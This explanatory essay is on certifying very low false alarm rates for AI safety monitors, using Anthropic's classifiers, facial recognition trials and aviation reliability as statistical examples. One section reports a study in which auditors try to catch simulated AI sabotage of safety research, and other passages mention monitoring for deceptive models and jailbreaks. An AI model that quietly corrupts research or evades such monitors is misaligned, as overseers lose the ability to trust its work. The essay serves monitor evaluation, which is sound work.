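# Certifying very low false alarm rates for AI safety monitors

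## What a one-in-a-million claim says

A safety monitor checks an AI model's inputs, outputs, written reasoning or internal activity and raises an alarm when it detects signs of possible harm. AI companies run monitors to catch people who misuse their models, for instance to plan a cyberattack or get instructions for a chemical weapon, and to catch models that deceive users or sabotage their own tasks. Depending on the monitor, an alarm may cut off an answer, send a conversation to a human reviewer or count against a customer's account.

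Monitors process a great deal of text, almost all of it innocent. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) describes how Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, searched about 481 million transcripts for tests of hacking skill during which a model had reached the open internet. It found four such tests. In that search, a monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of innocent transcripts would produce about 4.8 million false alarms. At a rate of one in a million, it would produce about 481, which a small team could read. This is why there is interest in very low false alarm rates and in certifying them, which means showing from evidence that the true rate is no higher than the stated one. Testing such a claim requires first defining what the rate is a rate of.

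### From score to alarm

Most monitors give each case a score and raise an alarm when the score is above a threshold the developer picks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind that Anthropic built against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to provide help it would normally refuse. One part of the system reads the user's input. Another reads the model's answer as it is written and, after every token (a word or a piece of one), estimates how likely the whole answer is to be harmful. The system stops the answer as soon as one estimate passes the threshold. In effect, an answer's score is its highest estimate, so a long answer has more chances to cause a false alarm than a short one.

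A later version works in two stages. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, first apply a probe, a very cheap calculation on numbers that the model computes anyway while it writes. The probe, in Anthropic's plain-language summary, "screens all traffic" and passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. For those exchanges the final score is a weighted sum:

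final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gives an exchange a score of 2 and the classifier gives it −1, the final score is 1.10 − 0.45 = 0.65, and the system refuses only if 0.65 is above the final threshold. A low score from the stronger classifier can thus prevent a refusal even when the probe's score is high. On live traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, while the whole system refused 0.05% of queries, so the alarm rates at the two thresholds differ by a factor of about 110. Anyone who reports an alarm rate for a staged monitor therefore has to specify which alarm they are counting.

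The basic quantities all come from one table of counts. As an invented example, suppose a monitor checks a million conversations, 1,000 of which are harmful.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Innocent | 999 | 998,001 | 999,000 |
| All | 1,799 | 998,201 | 1,000,000 |

The false alarm rate, also called the false positive rate, is the share of innocent cases that trigger an alarm. In the table, it is 999 out of 999,000, or 0.1%. The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of harmful cases that trigger an alarm, which is 800 out of 1,000, or 80%. A monitor with a false alarm rate of one in a million would raise about 1 false alarm on the same cases, instead of 999.

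The flag rate is the share of all cases that raise an alarm, here 1,799 out of a million, or about 0.18%. It mixes correct alarms with false ones. Its attraction is that a company can compute it without anyone deciding which cases were harmful. It also puts a ceiling on the false alarm rate: false alarms cannot outnumber alarms, so when harmful cases are rare the false alarm rate can be at most a hair above the flag rate. (Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is something else again, and depends heavily on how rare harm is.)

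### Unit, population, period and confidence

A monitor can evaluate a message, a conversation, an account or an agent run (a model working through a task over many steps). Its false alarm rate differs greatly between these units.

Take a monitor that wrongly flags one innocent message in a million, and suppose that its errors are independent. Write p for the rate per message and n for the number of messages a user sends. The user gets through all of them without a false alarm with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one false alarm is

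1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

which is close to n × p when that product is small. For p = 0.000001 and n = 1,000 the formula gives 0.0009995, or about one in a thousand. A service with a million such users would wrongly flag about a thousand of them. To promise one in a million per user, its monitor would need a rate of about one in a billion per message. The same arithmetic applies to an agent run of several hundred steps if the monitor scores each step and a single alarm marks the whole run.

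This calculation assumes that false alarms are independent. If one user's unusual hobby sets off the monitor repeatedly, the same number of false alarms falls on fewer people. Whatever the pattern, the average chance that a user gets a false alarm lies between p (if all the alarms fall on the same few users) and n × p (if no user gets more than one). These bounds differ by a factor of a thousand in the example, so a developer who wants to make a claim about users needs to count the users affected.

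The rate also depends on the population of queries it is measured on. Cunningham and colleagues tuned two of their systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. One was a version of the 2025 design, and the other was a single classifier that reads each answer together with the question. On Anthropic's own traffic, the first refused 0.073% of queries and the second 0.038%, an almost twofold difference. Part of the gap may come from timing, since each figure covers the first week after that system's deployment, and traffic differed between those weeks. Claiming that a rate measured in one week will hold in the next requires a separate argument.

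An average false alarm rate can also hide higher rates for some users. Sharma and colleagues found that their monitor's extra refusals were more noticeable on chemistry questions than on general traffic. A chemistry teacher therefore faces a higher false alarm rate than the headline figure, and the rate for a small profession can be fairly high even when the average is very low.

The claim also needs a confidence level, because the true rate may be higher or lower than the test's count suggests. Sharma and colleagues measured a 0.38 percentage point increase in refusals on 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations. They drew 95% error bars with the usual normal approximation. If we treat the increase as a plain count of 19, that method gives a range of roughly 0.21 to 0.55 percentage points.

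A complete claim might therefore be that, with 95% confidence, the monitor raised an alarm on at most one in a million innocent conversations in consumer chat traffic from March to May. If any part of this is missing, two people can agree on the number and still disagree about what would refute the claim.

### The detection rate at the same threshold

A buyer or regulator can't judge a monitor by its false alarm rate without also knowing its detection rate at the same threshold. A monitor that never raises an alarm has a false alarm rate of zero, but it catches no harmful cases. One that raises alarms at random on one case in a million has a false alarm rate of one in a million, but it catches only one harmful case in a million.

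Raising a fixed monitor's threshold reduces false alarms but misses more harm. Anthropic describes this tradeoff in terms of a "safety margin" around harmful requests, and it gave Claude Fable 5 a larger margin than earlier models, which meant blocking more benign requests. A better monitor can reduce both kinds of error. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company chose a wider margin for Fable 5.1 because of the model's stronger hacking skills, yet its updated safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch. This only ranks the two sets of safeguards, and the ranking could hold whether their false positive rates were near one in a hundred or one in a million.

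The same trade-off appears when comparing different monitors. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 22 language models judged 3,010 samples of AI behaviour, half of them harmless and half showing some misbehaviour. Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms, but the correlation between the two rates was only moderate (−0.54), and some models did fairly well on both. In an extreme case, the researchers trained a small model on examples of sycophancy, where an answer bends towards a hint in the prompt. Judged on detection rate alone, the trained model would have looked excellent, since it missed little in almost every category of misbehaviour, but it also raised alarms on 64% to 93% of the harmless samples.

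Sharma and colleagues first set limits on false positives, such as an increase of at most 0.5% on multi-turn WildChat conversations. They then tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. They also compared the detection rates of classifiers of different sizes at a fixed false alarm rate. A strict claim needs this kind of comparison, but limits of 0.5% and above are still far above one in a million.

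### Why AUROC does not help

Researchers often summarise a monitor with a single number, the AUROC, which is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate across all thresholds. The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one, counting ties as half. A perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

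AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, gives equal weight to all false alarm rates from 0 to 100%. Rates below one in a million take up a millionth of the plot's width, so detection rates there can change the area by at most 0.000001. Papers don't normally report AUROC to six decimal places, so a monitor's detection rate in that range could rise from 0 to 100% without visibly changing the reported figure.

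A monitor with a high AUROC can be useless at very low false alarm rates. Suppose, as an invented example, that monitor A scores every harmful case above 99% of innocent cases, but the other 1%, perhaps homework about toxins, score higher than any harmful case. Its AUROC is 0.99, but it catches nothing at any false alarm rate below 1%, because any threshold high enough to exclude some of that 1% also excludes every harmful case. Monitor B scores half of the harmful cases above every innocent case and scores the other half no differently from innocent cases. Its AUROC is only 0.75 (half of 1 plus half of 0.5), but it catches at least half of all harm with no false alarms, so it is the better monitor for someone who needs a false alarm rate of one in a million.

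### The rates developers publish

Anthropic has published figures for three systems that make useful reference points. The newest is self-assessment, which *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduced in October 2026. After each response, Claude receives a short instruction to assess the conversation, and its reply includes a priority score for human review.

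| System | Published figure | Unit and sample | Multiple of one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers, January 2025 (Sharma and colleagues) | 0.38 points more refusals | Conversations; 5,000 drawn at random from Claude.ai | 3,800 |
| Constitutional Classifiers++, January 2026 (Cunningham and colleagues) | 0.05% flag rate | Queries; production traffic, number not stated | 500 |
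| Self-assessment, October 2026 (Zhang and colleagues) | 1% false alarm rate | Conversations | 10,000 |

The 2025 figure is now mainly of historical interest. It was a large improvement on a prototype that refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, and the guarded model still refused 95% of held-out jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers. But the figure applied only to a monitor for chemical weapons. When the same team applied the method to rules that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the false positive rate on production traffic was about 1.74%.

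Cunningham and colleagues call their 0.05% refusal rate substantially lower than the earlier 0.38%, but the two are not directly comparable because the 2025 figure counts conversations and the 2026 figure counts queries. If errors were independent, a conversation of seven or eight queries at 0.05% each would have a refusal rate of about 0.38%. Errors within a conversation probably cluster, which would make the new system's rate per conversation lower than that, but the two figures alone are not enough to settle the comparison. A fairer comparison is with the team's own version of the 2025 design, which refused 0.073% of production queries. The new system refused about a third fewer. Two intermediate designs refused even less, 0.038% and 0.036%, but they cost far more to run, and paid attackers found serious vulnerabilities in them at a higher rate.

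It is also not entirely clear which period the 0.05% covers. In the main text, Cunningham and colleagues attribute it to a shadow deployment, in which a monitor scores live traffic without acting on it, from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. In an appendix, they say their production refusal rates come from the first week after deployment. They give no error bar. The 0.05% counts all flagged queries, including those correctly refused, so the false alarm rate on that traffic was at most about 500 per million queries. If errors were independent and occurred at that maximum rate, a user who sent 1,000 queries would have a 39% chance of at least one wrongful refusal.

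Self-assessment is the furthest from one in a million. At its 1% false alarm rate, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Both figures measure agreement with another monitor, and whether that counts as being right is disputed. The 1% rate is more tolerable because Zhang and colleagues use self-assessment as one layer among several, with a score that helps decide what people should look at first. A false alarm there takes some reviewing effort, whereas a false alarm from Constitutional Classifiers++ denies a user the answer. A developer who wanted to suspend accounts based on self-assessment alone would need a rate thousands of times lower, and would have to state it per account.

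## What an alarm is worth when real cases are rare

Someone who opens an alarm wants to know how likely it is to be correct. That probability is the monitor's precision. To calculate it, write b for the base rate (the share of all cases that are truly harmful), d for the detection rate and f for the false alarm rate. Out of N cases, b × N are harmful, and d × b × N of those raise an alarm. The other (1 − b) × N are innocent, and f × (1 − b) × N of them raise an alarm too. When we divide the correct alarms by all alarms, N cancels:

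precision = d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. The evidence here is the alarm.

Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day, 100 of them harmful, and its monitor detects 80% of the harmful ones. That makes 80 correct alarms a day. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the innocent conversations produce about 100,000 false alarms, so precision is about 0.08%, and a reviewer would read about 1,250 alarms for each real case. At a rate of one in a million, there are about 10 false alarms, so precision is 80 out of 90, or 89%.

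If harmful conversations drop from 100 a day to 10, the monitor catches 8 of them and still raises about 10 false alarms, so precision falls to 44%. Most of its alarms are now wrong, even though the monitor and its false alarm rate of one in a million haven't changed.

The same rule is easier to use with odds, the ratio of harmful to innocent cases:

odds after an alarm = odds before × d / f

An alarm multiplies the odds that a conversation is harmful by d / f. This ratio is 80 for the monitor with the 1% false alarm rate and 800,000 for the strict one. With 100 harmful conversations a day, the odds before an alarm are about 1 to 100,000, so an alarm from the strict monitor raises them to about 8 to 1. Half of all alarms are wrong when f is roughly d × b, which is 8 in a million for this service.

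Computer security met this problem decades ago, in software that watches a network for break-ins. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false alarm rate is what limits such software. The base-rate fallacy is the habit of judging an alarm by the quality of the detector while forgetting how rare the real thing is. The invented service shows why detection matters less. If its 1% monitor caught every harmful conversation, precision would rise only from 0.08% to 0.10%, whereas a tenfold cut in false alarms would raise it to 0.8%. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, the journal version, warns that a useful precision may require a false alarm rate too low to attain in some cases. (Confusingly, Axelsson's name for precision is the "Bayesian detection rate".)

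### Base rates move

An AI company's base rate can change suddenly. A new model with better hacking skills may attract people who had no use for the last one. A single group with automated accounts can send thousands of harmful requests in a day, then stop when the company blocks it. The base rate also differs between customers. Attempted cybercrime will make up very different shares of the requests to a homework helper for schools and a coding agent for the general public.

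If a campaign increased harmful conversations on the invented service to 1,000 a day, the strict monitor's precision would rise to 99%. If they dropped to one a day, precision would be about 7%. A monitor can even lower its own precision by working well. If bans drive attackers away, a larger share of the remaining alarms is false, and the monitor looks worse to the people reading them.

A certified false alarm rate therefore doesn't certify precision. The test behind the certificate uses innocent cases, which can't show how many attackers will turn up next month. A bound on precision would also need lower bounds on the base rate and the detection rate, and both are hard to get. Estimating the base rate means finding harmful cases, including those the monitor missed, and testers can measure the detection rate only on attacks they know about. A company can have people read a month's alarms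 and count how many were right, but that figure holds for that month's mix of users. The false alarm rate can also drift when innocent traffic changes, but a change in the number of attackers alone doesn't affect it.

Precision on a test set can be misleading for the same reason. Half of the samples in AutoMonitor-Bench show misbehaviour, which is sensible for comparing monitors. A monitor with 80% detection and a 1% false alarm rate would have a precision of 99% on a set like that, but only 0.08% on the invented service.

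### Auditors looking for sabotage

Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, worked through this arithmetic for a weak detector. They worry that an AI system doing safety research might quietly corrupt the results. A human researcher played the part of such a system, running ten new experiments honestly and then repeating nine of them, some twice, while aiming for a wrong headline conclusion. This produced 10 honest records and 12 sabotaged ones.

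Twenty-five auditors then carried out 104 audits, each of a single record. They had 90 minutes of working time per audit and could use AI assistants, rerun code and try their own experiments. They were told that each record had a 50% chance of being sabotaged. At the end of each audit, the auditor gave a probability of sabotage, which works like a monitor's score.

With an alarm threshold of 50%, the auditors flagged 30 of the 55 audits of sabotaged records and 17 of the 49 audits of honest ones. The detection rate was therefore 55% and the false alarm rate 35%, so d / f is about 1.6 and an alarm barely changes the odds of sabotage. If 1% of research projects were sabotaged and the two rates stayed the same, 10,000 audits would produce about 55 correct alarms and 3,435 false ones, so about 1.6% of alarms would be correct. For half the alarms to be correct at the same detection rate, the false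 alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.55%, about sixty times lower.

A stricter threshold didn't help much. At 70%, the auditors flagged 12 of the 55 sabotaged cases and 10 of the 49 honest ones, which is hardly better than picking at random. At 90%, they flagged two sabotaged cases and no honest ones. Shenoy and colleagues don't call that perfect precision, because seeing no false alarms in 49 honest cases doesn't establish that the false alarm rate is zero.

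Shenoy and colleagues present the 1.6% as an illustration. Nobody knows how often AI systems will sabotage research, one person produced all the sabotage in the study, and auditors who expected sabotage in 1% of cases instead of 50% would probably have raised fewer alarms. Still, part of the difficulty looks general, because honest research also has bugs, dead ends and odd choices of method, and an auditor has to tell these apart from deliberate ones. AI auditors scored somewhat higher than people (Claude Fable 5.1 had an AUROC of 0.73, against 0.59 for the human auditors), though the gap was within the statistical uncertainty. Both scores are far below what an auditor would need at a 1% base rate.

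### Errors per face or errors per alert

Police in London have been involved in a public argument about which error rate to quote for live facial recognition. The technology compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of people the police are looking for, and raises an alert when a face is similar enough to one on the list. The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, commissioned an outside assessment of its trials from the University of Essex, which produced *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019).

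Fussey and Murray had access to six live trials of the Met Police's facial recognition system, and could say with "absolute confidence" that 8 of 42 matches were correct (Davies, 2019, *Over 80% of facial recognition suspects flagged by London's Met Police*). The press turned this into the claim that 81% of the people flagged were innocent. The police preferred to divide the errors by the total number of faces scanned, which gave an error rate of 0.1%, according to Police Professional's *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*.

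The 81% is an upper limit, since some of the other 34 matches may have been right even though nobody could confirm them. A University of Essex summary more carefully calls the alerts "verifiably accurate" in less than 20% of cases. But even if all 34 were wrong, the two sides would not contradict each other.

Big Brother Watch, a group that campaigns against live facial recognition, reports that a deployment at Oxford Circus in February 2020 scanned 8,600 faces and produced seven false alerts and one genuine one. The false alarm rate was therefore about 0.08% (seven of 8,600 faces), but seven of the eight alerts were false, which is a precision of 12.5%.

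A per-face false alarm rate measures how likely the cameras are to mistakenly flag a passer-by who is not on any list, so it should not depend on the number of true matches. Big Brother Watch objects that the force's figure ignores true matches, which lets the force overstate the system's accuracy. That criticism is fair if the force uses the per-face rate to show how often alerts are right. An officer deciding whether to stop someone needs the per-alert figure.

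The system's record has since improved on both measures. The table compares Oxford Circus with the combined deployments from 6 January to 16 October listed in the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), and with a separate railway trial by the British Transport Police. The trial figures come from Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026).

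| Deployment | Faces | Alerts | False alerts | False alerts per million faces | Share of alerts that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Circus, February 2020 | 8,600 | 8 | 7 | 814 | 87.5% |
| Metropolitan Police, January to October 2026 | about 4.65 million | about 2,880 | 17 | 3.7 | 0.6% |
| London rail stations, to June 2026 | over 330,000 | 1 | 1 | about 3 | 100% |

The 17 false alerts are only those the force confirmed. The record also lists about 50 alerts as true but unconfirmed and leaves about a dozen unclassified. Even if all of these were mistakes, the share of false alerts would still be under 3%. In its "False Alert Rate" column, the force still divides by the number of faces. This makes the rates so small that errors are easy to make and hard to notice. At least one entry is too low by a factor of 100, giving 0.00008% for one false alert among 12,308 faces when the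 correct rate is 0.008%.

The railway trial had about the same false alarm rate as the Metropolitan Police, and its only alert was wrong. At the Metropolitan Police's rate of genuine alerts, the trial's first 330,000 faces would have produced about 200. Either very few people on the railway watchlist walked past the cameras or the system missed them, and we can't tell which from the counts. The trial went on to scan more than 500,000 faces and cost £320,000. Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that it ended with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. That is about two false matches per million faces, a rate that many developers of AI monitors would like to reach.

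### What a false alarm costs

How low the rate has to be depends on what happens after an alarm. Suppose a company will accept at most k false alarms for each correct one. Then f × (1 − b) can be at most k × d × b, which gives a limit on the false alarm rate:

f ≤ k × d × b / (1 − b)

For the invented service with 100 harmful conversations a day, the limit is about 8 times k per million. The values of k below are also invented, and people will disagree about them. For simplicity, each conversation belongs to a different user.

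| What follows an alarm | False alarms accepted per correct one | Highest false alarm rate | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person takes a second look | 100 | 800 per million | 8,000 |
| The company bans the user | 0.1 | 0.8 per million | 8 |
| The company reports the user to the police | 0.01 | 0.08 per million | 0.8 |

On these assumptions, a false alarm rate of one in a million is roughly what a company needs if it bans people after a single alarm. Automatic police reports would need a rate more than ten times lower. If an alarm only prompts a second look, the rate could be hundreds of times higher, but people would have to read the flagged cases. At five minutes each, 8,000 false alarms a day would keep more than 80 people busy full time.

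Blocking an answer is more severe than giving it a second look but less severe than banning the user. Constitutional Classifiers++, Anthropic's two-stage monitor, refused 0.05% of production queries. If one query in 100,000 was harmful, at most 2% of those refusals were correct, even if the monitor caught every harmful query. A company might reasonably accept 49 needless refusals to stop one set of instructions for a chemical weapon, but it would have a much harder time defending 49 needless bans.

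The obvious way to tolerate a higher false alarm rate is to have a person decide whether an alarm leads to a penalty. According to *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, when hackers are few, acting on every signal is costly, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. The paper proposes "waiting-time policies" that set how an operator responds. But people who see mostly false alarms may stop paying attention. Lecture notes from the University of Texas at Austin warn that frequent false alarms can lead operators to ignore a detector or switch it off.

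Reviewers can also trust the alarm too much, and then their review protects nobody. Fussey and Murray found a "presumption to intervene" among the officers in the trials they observed. More recent figures, from the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), are better. Of the ten people falsely flagged in the year to September 2025, officers didn't stop four, spoke to the other six for under five minutes each, and arrested none. South West Londoner reports that after another false alert, officers held a man named Thompson for 30 minutes, asked for his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest, although he showed them several identity documents. The alerts were all the same kind of error, and the effect on each person depended on how the officers responded.

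Setting the limit from k alone has another problem, which is that the permitted false alarm rate rises with the base rate. If harmful conversations on the invented service went up tenfold, the company could wrongly ban 80 people a day instead of 8 and still have ten correct bans for each wrong one. An innocent customer has no reason to accept a higher risk of a ban because more attackers have signed up. This is a good argument for certifying the false alarm rate itself. A cap on that rate limits the risk to innocent users however many attackers there are, although it doesn't guarantee a particular precision.

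## How many test cases a bound requires

A cap on the false alarm rate is only useful if someone can show that a monitor stays under it. The simplest way to do this is to run the monitor on innocent cases and count the alarms. The calculations below assume that the cases are independent, come from the same traffic the cap applies to, and really are innocent.

### A test with no false alarms

Suppose a monitor raises no alarm on n innocent cases. If its true false alarm rate is p, it gets through one case without an alarm with probability 1 − p, and through all n with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

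(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The solution is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p, so n × p is about −ln(0.05), or 2.996, and the bound is about 3/n. To claim a rate of at most one in a million, a developer needs 2,995,731 clean cases. At 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n, and the developer needs about 4.6 million.

Medical researchers call this the rule of three, and they use it when a drug trial has not shown a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety evidence, notes that the rule also applies to subgroups. If a monitor raises no false alarms on 3 million conversations, 3,000 of them about chemistry homework, the test supports a bound of one in a million overall but only one in a thousand for chemistry homework.

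The bound is an upper limit on the false alarm rate, not an estimate of it. A monitor with 1,000 clean cases gets a bound of 0.3% whether its true rate is 0.1% or one in a billion. According to the drug safety guide, regulators have companies use the rule to assign frequencies to some side effects that emerge only after a drug goes on sale. This treats the bound as an estimate and can make a side effect look more common than it is.

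The formula is also useful for planning. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give an example with a cancer drug that causes permanent hearing loss in up to 31% of patients. Because 31% is a high bound, a small trial is enough to show that a protective treatment lowers the rate. If seven patients take the drug with the treatment and none loses any hearing, the researchers can say with 90% confidence that the rate is now below 31%.

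n must count the same unit that the claim is about. Claiming a false alarm rate of one in a million per user requires testing on 3 million users, each with their full message history. If a typical user sends 1,000 messages, that is 3 billion messages.

### A test with some false alarms

When the test produces x false alarms, the same reasoning applies, but the 5% now refers to the chance of seeing x or fewer. The bound is the value of p that solves

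P(0 alarms) + P(1 alarm) + … + P(x alarms) = 0.05,

where the probability of exactly k alarms is the binomial one, C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of n. Statisticians call this the exact or Clopper-Pearson bound, after the two who published it in 1934. With x = 0, it reduces to the zero-error bound.

| False alarms in the test | Upper bound at 95% confidence | Cases needed to claim one in a million | Bound from 5,000 cases, per million |
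|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / n | 3.0 million | 600 |
| 1 | 4.7 / n | 4.7 million | 950 |
| 2 | 6.3 / n | 6.3 million | 1,260 |
| 3 | 7.8 / n | 7.8 million | 1,550 |

The last column uses the size of Anthropic's 2025 test of Constitutional Classifiers. A test of 5,000 conversations can't support any claim below about 600 in a million, however good the monitor is. It also barely separates good monitors from mediocre ones. A monitor with a true rate of 100 in a million would have a 61% chance of raising no alarms on 5,000 innocent conversations.

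For the 19 or so extra refusals in that test, the exact method gives a 95% range of 0.23 to 0.59 percentage points, only slightly higher than the range from the normal approximation. But the approximation fails when a test finds no errors, because it then gives error bars of zero width, which seem to prove that the monitor never errs.

A test that allows no false alarms needs the fewest cases to certify a monitor, but good monitors often fail it. A monitor with a true rate of one in 10 million, ten times better than the claimed limit of one in a million, has a 26% chance of raising at least one false alarm in 3 million cases. If the developer instead plans for 7.8 million cases and allows up to three false alarms, the same monitor passes 99% of the time. A monitor exactly at the limit passes either test 5% of the time, so the larger test does not make it easier for bad monitors to pass.

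### What 95% confidence means

"95% confidence" describes the test method, not the probability that the true rate is below the bound. If the true rate is above one in a million, a test on 3 million cases has less than a 5% chance of producing no false alarms.

The two readings can differ greatly. Suppose developers submit 1,000 monitors for certification. Ten almost never raise a false alarm, and the other 990 have a true false alarm rate of 1.5 in a million. All ten good monitors will probably pass a test of 3 million cases. Each of the other 990 has only about a 1.1% chance of passing, so about 11 of them will pass too. More than half of the certificates are then wrong, although every test met its stated confidence level. This is the base-rate fallacy again, applied to monitors instead of conversations.

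In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) call the standard reading of a confidence statement "rather contrived", because it depends on a set of experiments that nobody performed. They prefer Bayesian statistics, which gives a probability for the claim itself but requires the assessor to state beforehand how likely different rates are.

### Choices made after seeing the results

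The bound assumes that the developer finalized the monitor before the test. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a monitor, all with a true rate of exactly one in a million, and runs each on the same 3 million cases. Each version has a 5% chance of a clean result. If the versions err on different cases, the chance that at least one comes out clean is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the developer keeps that version and reports a bound of 3/n, the bound no longer carries 95% confidence, because the developer selected the version for a lucky result. The same error can occur when a developer tests 20 combinations of thresholds in a multi-stage monitor and keeps a clean one.

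The developer can account for the search by testing the chosen version on fresh cases or by dividing the allowed 5% by the number of candidates. With 20 candidates, the second method allows 0.25% for each, which raises the zero-error bound to 6/n, so the developer needs 6 million clean cases.

Choosing a single threshold on the test data need not invalidate the bound if the developer sets the rule in advance and leaves the scoring alone. Suppose the rule is to put the threshold at the highest innocent score in the set. The monitor then raises no alarms on that set by construction, but the bound of 3/n still holds. The true rate at that threshold can exceed p only if all n scores fell below the level that a share p of innocent cases exceed, and the chance of that is again (1 − p)ⁿ. The bound fails if the developer picks whichever threshold gives the best count after seeing the scores, or retrains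 the monitor until the high-scoring innocent cases score lower. It is safer to choose the threshold on one set of cases and count alarms on another.

Extending a test until the monitor passes has a similar effect. A tester might plan for 3 million cases, then extend the test to 4.7 million if one false alarm turns up, to 6.3 million if there are two, and to 7.8 million if there are three. Each step uses a correct row of the table. But a monitor with a true rate of exactly one in a million has four chances to pass, which raises its overall chance of passing from 5% to about 11%. With no limit on extensions, it would eventually pass. The tester has to decide the number of cases and how many false alarms to allow before starting, or use a method designed for repeated looks.

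Developers also tend to fix the cause of a false alarm and then count the rest of the test as clean. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix can introduce new faults, and that the possible damage from a bad fix has no upper limit. The old cases are therefore weak evidence about the repaired system. Salako and Muhammad (2026) study monitors in self-driving cars in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. They similarly restrict their results to the time between significant changes, such as further training or a new decision threshold. However, if the scores stay the same, raising the threshold can only remove false alarms, so an existing bound still holds.

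### The chance that the next cases are clean

The Bayesian calculation answers a question that users may care about more, which is how the monitor will do on cases it hasn't seen yet. Suppose the assessor starts with a uniform prior, meaning that every false alarm rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The average of (1 − p)ⁿ over all these rates is 1/(n + 1), which is the probability of n clean cases. The probability of n + m clean cases is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next m cases are clean, given that the first n were:

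(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

When m equals n, this probability is almost exactly one half, so after 3 million clean cases there is an even chance of getting through another 3 million without a false alarm. The invented service in the previous section handles 10 million conversations a day, so it would have a 23% chance of getting through its first day without a false alarm. The expected number of false alarms that day would be about three.

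Littlewood and Strigini derived the same result for software that runs continuously. After a period without failure, there is an even chance that the next failure comes within another period of the same length. Without other evidence, an assessor who wants an even chance of a billion failure-free hours must first observe the software running for a billion hours without failure.

They concede that this prior is unrealistic, since engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. A uniform prior can seem too pessimistic, because it treats a false alarm rate of 70% as being as plausible as any other. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) warn in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* that it can also be too optimistic when failures are rare or absent. It puts nearly all of its probability on high rates, which a test with no false alarms quickly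 rules out. An assessor whose doubts centre on a rate of 1.5 in a million, as in the example of the 1,000 monitors, would keep far more of those doubts after the same test.

### Why aviation gave up on testing alone

Littlewood and Strigini argued that no available evidence could show that complex software met the strictest reliability targets of their time. Civil aircraft had to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours, and a processor for urban trains had to have less than one failure per trillion hours. These targets are much stricter than those for any AI monitor.

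In their central example, software must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, and it has passed a test of 1,000 hours without failure. They calculated what an assessor would have to believe before the test to accept afterwards that the software meets the requirement. In one solution, the test raises the assessor's estimate of that chance from 46% to 50%. In another, the estimate starts at 49.9%. Almost all the confidence comes from what the assessor believed before the test. The equivalent for a monitor would be to test 1,000 innocent cases without a false alarm and then claim an even chance of getting through a million without one.

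Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns, because testing reveals common faults first and rare ones remain. In data from one command and control system, the average time between failures grew 3.7-fold while total testing time grew almost twelvefold. Developers who fix a monitor's false alarms one at a time can expect the same pattern.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA calculated how much testing aviation would need. Their target was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this target fails on average once in 10 billion hours. A single copy would have to run for more than a million years before the first expected failure, and 10,000 copies running in parallel would still need 114 years. In practice, even more testing would be needed, because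 a single failure gives a very imprecise estimate of the failure rate.

Butler and Finelli also described an exception. The amount of testing depends on the number of inputs, so a system that receives few inputs in service is much easier to test, provided that testers can run the inputs quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, testing takes 1.14 million years for software that handles ten inputs a second, 1.32 years for software that handles one a day, and 16 days for software that handles one a month. They thought the exception had little practical value for flight control, where the software handles many inputs a second and each test takes significant time.

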